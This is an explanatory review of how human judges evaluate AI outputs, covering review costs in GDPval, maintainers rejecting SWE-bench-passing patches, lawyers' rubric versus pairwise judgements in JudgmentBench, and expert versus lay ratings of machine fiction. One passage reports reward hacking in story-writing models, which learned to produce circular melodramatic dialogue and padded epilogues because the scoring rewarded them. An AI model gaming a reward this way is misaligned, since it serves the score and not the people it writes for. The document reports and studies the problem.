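M is the model's working time, R is the review time, H is the time a professional needs to do the task alone, and w is the model's win rate. For GPT-5, the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, only 44 minutes less than working alone. If w rose to 0.85 and nothing else changed, the total would drop to 174 minutes, and almost two-thirds of that would be review.

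A manager would then be tempted to skip the review. Whether that is sensible depends on how bad the losses are, which the win rate does not measure. If a model loses 15% of comparisons and 3% of those losses are catastrophic, the same share as for GPT-5, about one deliverable in 220 is catastrophic. That might be tolerable for a stage plan but not for a nursing care plan. The true figure could be higher, because graders may have missed dangerous errors and counted those deliverables as wins. Newer models may have a different share of catastrophic losses, so evaluators need to measure severity again instead of relying on the 2025 figure.

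### Maintainers review code that passed its tests

Open-source software projects have maintainers who decide whether each proposed change, or patch, is good enough to merge or needs revision. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used maintainers to check SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark in which models try to fix real problems from such projects and automated tests determine whether they succeeded.

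METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches by five models, of which 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They did not know which patches came from models. They decided whether to accept each patch, gave a reason for any rejection, and could earn a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

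The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Its averages imply that maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, or about 54% after the adjustment (0.37 / 0.68). METR concludes that maintainers would still reject roughly half of the passing patches.

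Dividing by 0.68 is correct if maintainers wrongly reject 32% of good patches but never accept a bad one. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, the share of good AI patches would be (0.37 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 47%. The 68% baseline is based on 47 patches, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted acceptance rate between 46% and 68%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

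Some of the rejected human patches were probably close to acceptable. On average, maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to acceptable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher. METR repeated the analysis with 80% as the passing mark and again found that the models' scores fell to roughly half of their test scores. The result therefore does not depend on maintainers being strict about final details.

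Maintainers rejected some patches because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because they broke existing code or did not solve the original problem, faults the tests had missed. Maintainers also looked at patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and METR found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to both sides. Models had a single attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise their work after feedback. But maintainers overlooked the absence of tests they would normally require, and might have recognised some of the human patches. METR does not claim that models are incapable of writing acceptable code, and it suggests that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the acceptance rate is weak evidence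 about current models. The gap between passing a test and satisfying a maintainer is still a good reason to check new benchmarks in the same way, and METR suspects that GDPval-AA has a similar problem.

METR also measured how often professionals would accept the human work, which GDPval did not measure. A win over a human deliverable means little if the grader would have rejected that deliverable too. After more than an hour with two deliverables, a grader could say in a minute whether each was fit for use.

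## JudgmentBench: lawyers use rubrics and direct comparisons on the same tasks

HealthBench uses rubrics and GDPval uses comparisons, so neither can show which method measures quality better. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study by researchers at Stanford University, the data company Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey, had practising lawyers use both methods on the same 30 legal tasks. The researchers had designed the outputs to differ in quality, and the comparisons matched the intended ranking far better than the rubric scores did. But much of that success may come from a preference for longer answers.

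### Comparative judgement

Education researchers build scales from many pairwise comparisons, a method they call "comparative judgement". The theory dates from 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone described in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how methods for comparing weights and shades of grey could also measure the quality of handwriting or English compositions.

Thurstone's starting point was that a reader's impression of an essay varies from one occasion to the next, so the better of two essays sometimes looks worse. This happens more often when the essays are close in quality, which means that the share of judgements each essay wins shows how far apart they are. In the simplest version of the law:

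S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × x₁₂

S₁ and S₂ are the two essays' positions on the scale, and x₁₂ is the first essay's share of wins converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. The scale's unit is how much a reader's impression of a single essay typically varies. If readers prefer the first essay 84% of the time, x₁₂ is 1 and the essays are 1.41 units apart. At 67%, they are 0.62 units apart. The Bradley-Terry model behind Chatbot Arena's ratings works the same way but uses a slightly different curve.

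The law originally described one person judging the same pair many times. Thurstone thought it could also describe a group of people, as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features.

Researchers have since used the method for school essays, mathematics exams and cold-brew coffee. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough for a reliable scale. Researchers can check reliability by dividing the raters into two random groups, building a scale from each group's comparisons and correlating the two scales. This underestimates reliability because each scale uses only half the data. An algorithm that chooses new pairs based on earlier results can make a scale look more reliable than it is.

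### Building an order into the outputs

To test rubrics against direct comparisons, the researchers created outputs with an order they had chosen in advance, because a fair test needs a standard that comes from neither method. If rubric scores were the standard, any comparison that disagreed with them would be wrong by definition, and vice versa. Agreement among lawyers would not settle the matter either, since they could agree for bad reasons. Court results are also a poor guide, because a strong brief can lose when the facts are against the client.

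The tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection that Harvey compiled. Sixteen concerned business transactions, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in the client's favour, and 14 concerned litigation, such as preparing questions for a first interview with a defendant. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did every task at three levels of quality. Each prompt set the same level ("excellent", "good" or "intermediate") for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience had reviewed several ways of creating differences in quality and considered this one a realistic imitation of the variation in junior lawyers' work. The model wrote 50 versions for each task at each level, so that the results would not depend on one unusual text.

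Fifty-one lawyers rated the outputs. Eleven worked at two large US firms and took part without extra pay, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI. Their median experience was ten years. Each lawyer received the tasks in random order and alternated between rubric scoring and direct comparison. On a rubric task, the lawyer scored one output from each level against criteria that legal experts had written and other experts had reviewed. On a comparison task, the lawyer judged all three pairs and could not call a tie. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

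### What the two methods recovered

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the output from the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For rubrics, the output with the higher score wins, and equal scores count as half a win. The gap between the win rates is 12.7 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Differences in how harshly lawyers score don't explain the gap either, because each lawyer scored all three levels of a task. The rubrics did better on litigation (a correlation of 0.43) than on transactions (−0.09).

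The two correlations make the methods look much further apart than the win rates do, because each correlation uses the pooled judgements of many lawyers. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 93% of the time. If each is right only 54% of the time, the majority will be right 64% of the time. Pooling therefore widens a 13-point gap between individual judgements to 29 points.

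The pooled results were close to this prediction. These are the numbers of tasks, out of 30, on which each method put the two levels in the intended order:

| Levels compared | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 28 | 18 |
| Excellent above good | 25 | 16 |
| Excellent above intermediate | 29 | 17 |

With three outputs and no ties, the rank correlation is 1 for the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 for the reverse order. An average of 0.908 therefore means that most tasks were ranked in exactly the intended order. None of the three rubric results is distinguishable from chance.

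The correlation is the relevant figure for a benchmark with many raters, but a law firm that asks one partner which of two memos is better should expect a figure closer to the 67%.

The lawyers often disagreed. Two lawyers who compared the same levels on the same task made the same choice only 55.3% of the time, and a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time. Independent raters who each favour the intended order 67% of the time would agree on about 56% of pairs, so the lawyers seem to have shared little beyond a modest tendency to favour that order. However, they usually saw different versions of the outputs, which must account for some of the disagreement.

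*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026), a review of legal grading, lists an inter-rater reliability of 0.44 for the rubric scores. The lawyers thus agreed moderately on scores that barely followed the intended order of quality. Adding more raters would not correct a rubric that tends to give "good" outputs more points than "excellent" ones.

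### Why the rubrics missed the differences

When the researchers compared outputs from different levels on each criterion that awards points, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent outputs earned more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. The rubrics had an average of 13 criteria, so an excellent and an intermediate output would typically differ on about three of them, and nearly half of those differences would favour the intermediate output. One rubric, for a question about which form to file when shareholders contest a company's proposal, had only two criteria. Two answers that reach the same correct conclusion can easily tie on such a rubric, even if one explains it better.

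The rubrics may also have measured something other than what the prompts varied. Harvey explained the purpose of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics, and 80% of these matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, mostly completeness. A lawyer who noticed that one memo had a better feel for what a judge would accept could say so in a comparison, but might find no criterion for it in the rubric. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against these rubrics but weaker evidence against rubrics in general. A criterion such as "says which objection is most likely to succeed, and why" might have separated the levels better.

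Nagl similarly points out that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. Nagl also objects that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they discuss. The researchers did test outputs with mixed profiles, such as excellent depth with intermediate nuance. GPT-5.4 favoured the output with the better average 58% of the time in comparisons and 45% with rubrics. The gap was about the same as before, but the test relied on one automated grader, and prompts still created the differences.

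Comparisons also matched the intended order more often than rubrics did for all eight automated graders in the study. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the higher level in 89.0% of comparisons, well above the lawyers' 66.9%, but in only 46.5% of its rubric scores. This doesn't show that Opus was the better judge of legal work, because the intended order reflects how another Claude model interpreted "excellent", and a related model may detect what that model treats as excellent more easily than a lawyer does. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from a different company, also reached 82.0%, so the relationship between the Claude models explains at most part of Opus's result.

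GPT-5.4's rubric scores show how deductions can hide a difference:

| Level | Points earned | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The excellent outputs earned the most points but also lost the most for faults such as invented or irrelevant material. Without deductions, GPT-5.4 scored the excellent output above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. For the lawyers, the share rose only from 57% to 63%. If GPT-5.4's deductions were justified, the excellent outputs contained more faults, and a client might have been right to prefer the intermediate ones.

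### A preference for longer answers

Lawyers might have favoured the higher levels simply because those answers were longer. The researchers tested this by making the longer output the worse one, and found that about 66% of the preference advantage was associated with length.

Any such estimate needs an assumption about how length and quality combine. The simplest is that their effects add up and that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it. Suppose raters choose the better output 68% of the time when it is longer and 44% when it is shorter. The midpoint is 56%, so quality adds 6 percentage points to the 50% expected by chance, and length adds or subtracts 12. Length then accounts for two-thirds of the original 18-point lead over chance. The estimate would be wrong if, for example, raters prefer extra length in a strong memo but not in a weak one.

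This finding considerably weakens the case for comparisons. If the same share applied to the comparisons' 12.7-point lead over rubrics, only about 4 points would remain. But some of the effect of length may be legitimate, because completeness was one of the six qualities and covering another risk makes a memo longer.

The researchers also tried to predict preferences using only surface features: word counts, sentence length, readability, headings and lists. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini. This suggests that presentation influenced the lawyers, although better legal work may also be easier to read.

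### Senior lawyers matched the intended order least

If expertise made people better at recognising the intended order, the most experienced lawyers should have done best. They did worst:

| Years of experience | Lawyers | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4–7 | 14 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8–11 | 15 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12–15 | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16–19 | 3 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
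| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% | 50.6% |

The percentages are win rates for the higher level. Two other lawyers did not report their experience. The groups at both ends are small, so a few unusual lawyers could have changed their results, but the decline in the comparisons is fairly steady.

Senior lawyers may have scored low because they read less carefully or no longer do this kind of work themselves, or because they have different standards. A partner may prefer a two-page memo that answers the client's question to one that explores every ambiguity, even though the second would count as "excellent" under the prompt. In that case, the low score would result from a fault in the intended order.

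JudgmentBench can't distinguish between these explanations because its raters mostly saw different texts. Asking several senior lawyers to explain their choices on identical pairs would help. The intended order avoids favouring either method, but it is only one definition of good legal work.

### When comparisons take longer

In JudgmentBench, a comparison took about 40% as long as a rubric score, but the time saved depends on the number of outputs. Three outputs need three scores or three comparisons, so comparing them is faster. But if each of 100 outputs appears in ten comparisons, the set needs 500 comparisons, since each covers two outputs. That would take 16 hours at the lawyers' median speed, while scoring each output once with a rubric would take about 8 hours. If two lawyers scored each output, the total time would be about the same for both methods.

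A study from the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS found comparisons to be the slowest method. The study, *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* by Popp, Keck and colleagues, compared six ways of collecting human judgements of the same texts. Two were spoken and written feedback. The other four were direct ratings on a five-point scale, pairwise comparisons, yes-or-no questions about each criterion, and best-worst scaling, in which a rater sees four texts and picks the best and the worst. Five people used each of these four methods on eight short answers, two from each of four models.

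| Method | Average session | Overall order of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 26 minutes | GPT-4, Llama, Luminous, Mistral |
| Yes-or-no questions | 33 minutes | GPT-4, Llama, Luminous, Mistral |
| Best-worst scaling | 38 minutes | GPT-4, Llama, Luminous, Mistral |
| Pairwise comparison | 61 minutes | GPT-4, Luminous, Llama, Mistral |

Eight texts make 28 pairs, so each comparison took about 2.2 minutes and each direct rating about 3.3. In both studies, a single comparison was faster than a single rating, but covering all the texts in the Fraunhofer study took far more comparisons than ratings. Three of the five people who made comparisons called the process tedious or exhausting, and some resorted to skimming. Popp and colleagues estimate that a properly sized study of the four models would cost €169 with direct ratings and €3,673 with pairwise comparisons. These figures are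 rough because the required numbers of participants were estimated from groups of only five.

GPT-4 came first overall with every method, but the order of the other models varied. The middle two swapped places in the pairwise results, where Llama also came last for comprehensibility. With five raters per method, chance could explain these changes. The models are also long obsolete, but it is plausible that for newer models too, changing the method may reorder those that are close together but will usually not displace one with a large lead.

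Even GPT-4's first place depended on how the researchers chose the answers. They picked one of the best and one of the worst from each model. GPT-4's better answer usually lost to the other models' better answers, but its worse answer beat their worse ones, which gave it the highest average. A company that lets its staff generate several drafts and keep the best might prefer another model.

### What rubrics still offer

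JudgmentBench suggests using comparisons by default for legal evaluations, and rubrics only when an evaluator needs to know why one output is better. Nagl disagrees about exams, arguing that rubrics should remain the default there. A student who fails a German law exam is entitled to the main reasons for the grade, and learning that other scripts won more comparisons does not give the student those reasons. A pass mark also has to mean the same thing every year, and ranking one year's scripts cannot guarantee that.

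With a rubric, a second examiner can check whether the criteria were sensible and whether the first examiner applied them correctly. Nagl cites a German mock exam in which the spread between graders' marks was 5.25 points without a marking scheme and 2.94 with one. Evaluators can also reuse a rubric when a new model appears, but to add that model to a ranking they must first compare its outputs with older ones.

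Rubrics can also do much better than they did in JudgmentBench. Nagl describes a study of 205 student answers from four US law exams. GPT-5's scores correlated with the professors' grades at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used their rubrics and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it didn't. Having GPT-5 compare pairs of answers using the rubrics brought no further improvement. Students often miss whole issues, which rubrics detect well. The outputs in JudgmentBench all came from one capable model given the same documents, so they probably covered mostly the same issues. If frontier models increasingly include everything a rubric requires, rubrics will distinguish them less well, and evaluators will need either direct comparisons or criteria for depth and judgement.

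A grader with a detailed rubric can still miss a fatal mistake. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, an automated grader that had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written court judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores of 8 to 37.

The methods can be combined. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, had a model compare pairs of responses and derive new criteria, which they added to human-written rubrics for training. Evaluators could similarly ask lawyers to compare memos and explain each choice, then turn the most common reasons, such as "tells the client what to do next", into criteria. Before relying on the new rubric, evaluators should check that it predicts other lawyers' choices on new pairs, including pairs in which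 the shorter memo is better.

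## Fiction and literary prose: trained writers and ordinary readers

Trained writers and ordinary readers have reached opposite judgments of the same machine-written fiction passages. Fiction has no common purpose, whereas lawyers who disagree about a legal memo's style still agree that it has to help a client.

Two versions of a restaurant scene show what trained writers and ordinary readers disagree about. Both imitate the French writer Annie Ernaux, and in both the narrator and a parent sit among richer guests. One version explains that the two felt uncomfortable with the luxury and did not know how to say so. In the other, the narrator watches a girl eating and remarks, "In those days, I didn't know what yogurt was." *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that two trained writers separately preferred the yogurt version and objected to the explanations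 in the other. A reader who just wants to know what is going on might prefer the explanations.

### A contest in imitation

The scene comes from a larger experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes, nearly all of whom had a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) or were studying for one. The writers imitated 50 celebrated authors, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney, in passages of up to 450 words. For each passage, they received 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit.

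GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro then wrote passages from the same instructions. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on selected material) separately for each of 30 living authors. They bought the author's books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. Then they trained the model to produce the original passage from the description, a task it repeated thousands of times for each author. They left the passage that the human writers had imitated out of the training data. The median cost was $81 per author.

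The 28 writers also served as expert judges, though never of their own work. The other judges were 516 college-educated readers from the US and UK, recruited online. Judges compared pairs of passages with the same content, one written by a human and one by a machine, without knowing which was which. They decided which was better written or which was closer to a passage by the real author. On each question, three trained writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair.

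The study reports its results as odds ratios, where a number above 1 favours the machine. The ratio appears to divide the odds that a machine passage won by the odds that a human one did, so a win rate of w gives a ratio of (w / (1 − w))². The win rates in brackets come from this formula:

| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
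| Trained writers, closeness to the author | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers, closeness to the author | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The figure of 8.16 does not mean odds of 8 to 1, or a win rate of 89%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that the human passage won at least two of the three expert verdicts in 18.9% of these pairs. Human passages must therefore have received at least 12.6% of the votes, more than the 11% that an 89% win rate would leave them.

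Trained writers rejected the prompted models' passages almost three times out of four, while general readers slightly preferred them. Once the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred their passages. The gap between the two groups' quality judgments shrank from about 30 percentage points to 12 but remained statistically significant.

The study tested something narrower than its title suggests. The human writers were imitating another author's voice, and one of them later described the task as labour done for pay. They worked from 20 excerpts, while the fine-tuned models were trained on nearly everything the author had published, so it is not surprising that the models came closer to the style. The 450-word passages were also too short to show whether a model could sustain a plot.

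The two conditions differed in more than the training. The first used three models and 50 authors, while the second used one model, 30 authors and only 30 machine passages, each paired with three human ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues say their results hold up when they allow for related judgements. Even so, the trained writers' 58% on quality is a modest lead based on few texts.

### What each group noticed

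The trained writers agreed with one another much more than lay readers did. Chakrabarty and Dhillon analysed the same experts alongside a smaller panel of 131 lay readers, and report kappas for judgements of quality of 0.41 to 0.67 among experts and 0.07 to 0.22 among lay readers. If the two passages in a pair were equally likely to win, these kappas would mean that two experts chose the same one roughly 70–84% of the time, and two lay readers 54–61%.

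When explaining their choices, lay readers often praised a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow, and called it moving without saying what moved them. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, whose own sentences are famously long. The experts wrote more about the narrator's point of view and particular images, and quoted lines to support their claims. Their explanations averaged 126 words, compared with 79 for lay readers. Some of this difference may come from effort rather than training, because experts earned $75 for every ten comparisons of quality, while the 516 general readers in the main study earned about $15 an hour.

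Recognisable machine phrasing explains part of the experts' dislike. Automatic AI detectors flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, those that a detector rated as more likely to be AI-written were less likely to win. The density of clichés statistically accounted for 16.4% of that link, and three features of style together accounted for 25.4%. The remaining three-quarters or so came from something the researchers had not measured. After fine-tuning, the style features accounted for essentially none of the link.

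### Fourteen questions about a story

Two years earlier, Chakrabarty had worked with a different team on *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), which set out what experts look for in creative writing. Eight professors, writers and MFA students proposed 126 ways to measure creativity in a short story. The researchers merged these into 14 yes-or-no questions under four headings from a well-known psychological test of creative thinking: fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. The questions include whether the ending feels "natural and earned" and whether the story has both a surface meaning and a subtext.

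Ten other experts applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the rest from one-sentence summaries of the magazine's stories, expanding their drafts until the lengths were similar. Three experts judged each story without knowing its source and gave a reason for each pass or fail. *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, Claude's 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%. The gap was especially large for subtext, where the magazine's stories passed 88.9% of the time and no model's passed more than 11.1%.

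The experts' average kappa on a single question was 0.41, ranging from 0.27 for coherence to 0.66 for subtext and for originality of theme. When the researchers counted how many questions each story passed, the correlation between experts was 0.69, which they describe as strong agreement. But the average *New Yorker* story passed 11.9 questions and the average GPT-3.5 story passed 1.2. If totals within each source varied by two or three questions, differences this large between the four sources could produce a correlation of 0.69 even if experts never agreed about which of two stories from the same source was better. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that experts could use the questions to rank stories of similar quality.

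The researchers also had the three models answer the questions. The models' average kappas with the experts' majority verdicts were between −0.01 and 0.04. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, points out that such results need context because the experts themselves agreed only moderately. That is fair, but the models' kappas were still far below the experts' 0.41. The models missed even the difference between the *New Yorker* stories and the machine-written ones. A rule that passed every *New Yorker* story on every question and failed every machine-written one would have reached a kappa of about 0.5.

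The crude rule uses only who wrote each story, yet on this collection it would look like a competent critic. Agreement with experts on a set like this therefore cannot show that a grader recognises good writing.

### Faults that editors mark

Writers' complaints about machine fiction have been fairly consistent. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a writing tool developed with writers, lists repetition, clichés, predictable, moralising endings, and a lack of subtext and symbolism. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* described phrases that look like metaphors but mean nothing. One quoted a line in which a character's laughter "transformed into an embrace of the sun's atmosphere".

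This false depth also appears when developers train models to write stories that score well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists faults that its training method added penalties for. One is dialogue that sounds dramatic but goes in circles, such as "I want to die" answered by "You are dead." Another is adding several epilogues after a story's natural end. The description of that penalty mentions more focused stories with lower scores, which suggests that the original scoring had rewarded the padding.

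Experts' corrections can train a better grader, at least for predicting what other experts will prefer. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used a collection of 1,282 machine-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, with scores from 1 to 10 before and after the edits. The researchers trained graders on most of these pairs and tested them on five sets of human preferences. These are the percentages of pairs in which each system chose the text that people preferred:

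| Texts compared | Judges | Trained grader | AI detector | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and machine texts | Experts | 99.8 | 100.0 | 7.5 |
| Stories from *Art or Artifice?* | Experts | 80.6 | 72.6 | 56.2 |
| Machine drafts and edited versions | Experts | 72.6 | 56.5 | 37.8 |
| Two human texts | Experts | 67.3 | 47.3 | 47.7 |
| Chatbot Arena answers | Crowd | 51.0 | 48.4 | 55.4 |
| Average | | 74.3 | 65.0 | 40.9 |

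GPT-4o almost always preferred machine writing to human writing. In one example, a model chose a machine-written version of a scene over Ernaux's own, and praised its clarity, flow and emotional depth. Lay readers mentioned much the same qualities.

The AI detector is not designed to measure quality, but it came second to the trained graders on average because experts consistently preferred the human text in the first set. It was useless for choosing between two human texts. The trained grader was right about two-thirds of the time on those, so it had learned something about writing beyond whether a person or an AI wrote it.

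The trained grader, however, predicted the crowd's votes no better than chance. Those votes are hard to predict, and no system in the study got more than 60% of them right. Still, a company would have little reason to expect this grader to help it please the public. A grader's taste therefore depends on whose judgements it is trained on, and ordinary readers' judgements are much easier to collect. *StoryAlign* (2026) mentions one collection of 43,827 pairs labelled by people, 34 times the number of edited paragraphs. The survey on narrative methods also describes a small model, trained on readers' reviews, that matched human ratings of whole books better than GPT-4o did.

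Nine professional writers also ranked three versions of each of 100 machine-written texts: the first draft, a random machine edit, and the grader's highest-scoring of 20 machine edits. The top-scoring edit did best, with an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the first draft. Writers agreed with the grader 55% of the time when two versions scored within half a point of each other, and 80% of the time when the gap was more than three points.

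The same paper's April 2025 conclusion that models were "far behind trained writers" deserves less weight. The researchers reached it after retraining the grader on paragraphs by award-winning authors, all assigned a score of 10, and published paragraphs by MFA students, all assigned 7.5. Nobody had rated those paragraphs individually. The labels trained the grader to give high scores to prose by accomplished human writers, and it then scored human prose above the models' prose.

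### Did the experts detect poor writing or machine writing?

The trained writers disliked the prompted passages but preferred the fine-tuned ones, so machine authorship alone cannot explain their dislike. They may have found the prompted passages worse written, or they may have recognised them as machine-made and marked them down for it, which they could no longer do once the telltale phrases had gone. Fine-tuning changed both the quality of the prose and how recognisable it was, so the reversal fits either explanation.

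Other evidence favours the first explanation. The nine writers who ranked edited texts had clear preferences even though a machine had produced every version. In *Art or Artifice?*, experts guessed who had written each story. They attributed more than 80% of GPT-4's stories to AI, but were more likely to attribute Claude's to an amateur than to AI. Claude's stories passed 30.0% of the tests and GPT-4's passed 27.9%, a gap that should have been much larger if the experts had been penalising machine authorship. The comparison isn't conclusive, since GPT-4's stories may have been better by enough to offset a penalty.

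Recognising the AI prose may still have influenced the trained writers' judgements. Spotting machine prose is a separate skill from literary judgement, and it seems to come from exposure. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, cited in *StoryScope* (2026), a paper on AI fiction, found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing are good at detecting its prose. Some of the trained writers had such exposure from teaching or editing students' essays. They also had a motive to pick the human's text, and one told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that "you want to always be picking the person".

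A cliché both weakens a passage and suggests that AI wrote it, so the two explanations overlap. An evaluator could separate them by giving experts the same clichéd passage and telling half of them that a person wrote it. If that half scored it higher, the difference would measure prejudice. All comparisons in the imitation study were blind, so it did not include this test.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers afterwards, and many said they had lost confidence in their judgement. But the interviewers had sent each writer 15 pairs to discuss, and the machine's passage had won in all of them. Anyone who saw only those pairs would overestimate how often it wins. A more informative comment came from a writer who admitted "looking primarily for just readability" and perhaps choosing the easier passage over the more distinctive one. Experts who judge short extracts in batches of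 ten may read more like lay readers than they would with a whole book.

### Readers and newer models in 2026

Ordinary readers also like machine fiction other than short imitations. A Villanova University study used three human stories and three AI versions based on them, with 1,682 readers, according to the *Beijing News* (2026). In *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, Mehrotra (2026) describes what appears to be the same study and reports that readers struggled to tell the two kinds apart and often rated the AI versions higher until they learned who had written them. Even with so many readers, one dull story among the three human ones could shift the result. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages, but people who choose to take such a quiz are not typical readers.

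It is less clear how experts would judge the newest models. The trained writers in the imitation study judged models from 2024, several generations behind Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. *Fabula* notes that models' apparent writing skills have improved with each release. The fine-tuning result also showed that even GPT-4o could lose the habits experts disliked, so their judgement of its prompted prose is weak evidence about a 2026 model. Newer models may have dropped those habits without fine-tuning, or may have acquired new ones that existing lists of faults don't include.

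### Whose taste should count

One reason to use experts is that they notice defects other readers miss, such as a metaphor that means nothing or a character who vanishes halfway through the story. These are defects even if most people skim past them, and an expert can point to the line so that another reader can check. Experts also agree with each other more than lay readers do, so a few experts give a clearer comparison between models than the same number of lay readers.

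But the writers may have agreed because they had similar training. All 28 lived in the US and were between 25 and 35, and most had attended similar writing programmes. One said these programmes push students to write in a "very specific" way, and another compared their "homogenizing impulse" to that of AI. A panel from 1950 might have agreed just as closely on different winners, since the programmes' advice has changed over time. Chakrabarty and Dhillon recall that it went from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s.

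*Art or Artifice?* has a similar weakness. The experts who proposed its questions refined them while reading a *New Yorker* story, and the researchers then used stories from the same magazine as their examples of excellence. The researchers acknowledge that the questions may reflect Western "highbrow" taste. A story could lose credit for using a single viewpoint, and a play for deliberately denying its audience a satisfying ending.

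Replacing the experts with fixed rules doesn't avoid this problem. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) argues that AI models cannot reliably tell good writing from bad, so it has them extract facts about a story and then applies rules drawn from narrative theory to those facts. It also holds that fiction often needs to delay resolving the questions it raises, which suits a mystery but would be wrong for a bedtime story.

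The case for relying on ordinary readers is that most fiction is written for them. If 70% of them prefer a passage because it is clear, an expert who finds it too explicit has not shown that they are mistaken. However, lay readers agree with each other so little that a win rate does not describe a single popular taste. Readers may also care about more than the text. If they like a story less after learning that a machine wrote it, a blind test leaves out something that matters to them, whether or not it should matter.

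Expert judgement therefore seems to deserve the most trust on faults that others can verify, such as empty metaphors, and the least on conventions, such as how much a narrator should explain. Readers are better placed to judge whether a fault bothers them. A thriller publisher has good reason to follow readers' votes even when MFA graduates object, but a literary magazine does not.

It is harder to tell whether repetition across stories bothers only trained writers or ordinary readers too, because readers can't see it in a single comparison. One expert in *Art or Artifice?* noticed that "inky sky" and "etched" kept turning up in different stories. A reader who sees "inky sky" once may like it and vote accordingly. Evaluators could have general readers rate ten stories by the same model in a row, and see whether their ratings fall faster than for ten stories by different people. If they do,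 the experts noticed early what other readers also dislike once they have read enough of the model's stories.

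## TASTE: researchers discuss and revise their ratings of research proposals

The writers who judged fiction agreed with one another moderately well, but when two AI safety researchers rated research proposals independently, they preferred the same proposal in only 53% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) got a clearer signal in *TASTE* by having the same researchers discuss their disagreements, then keeping only the researchers' most confident judgements. *TASTE* uses these judgements to test whether AI models can identify which proposals researchers prefer.

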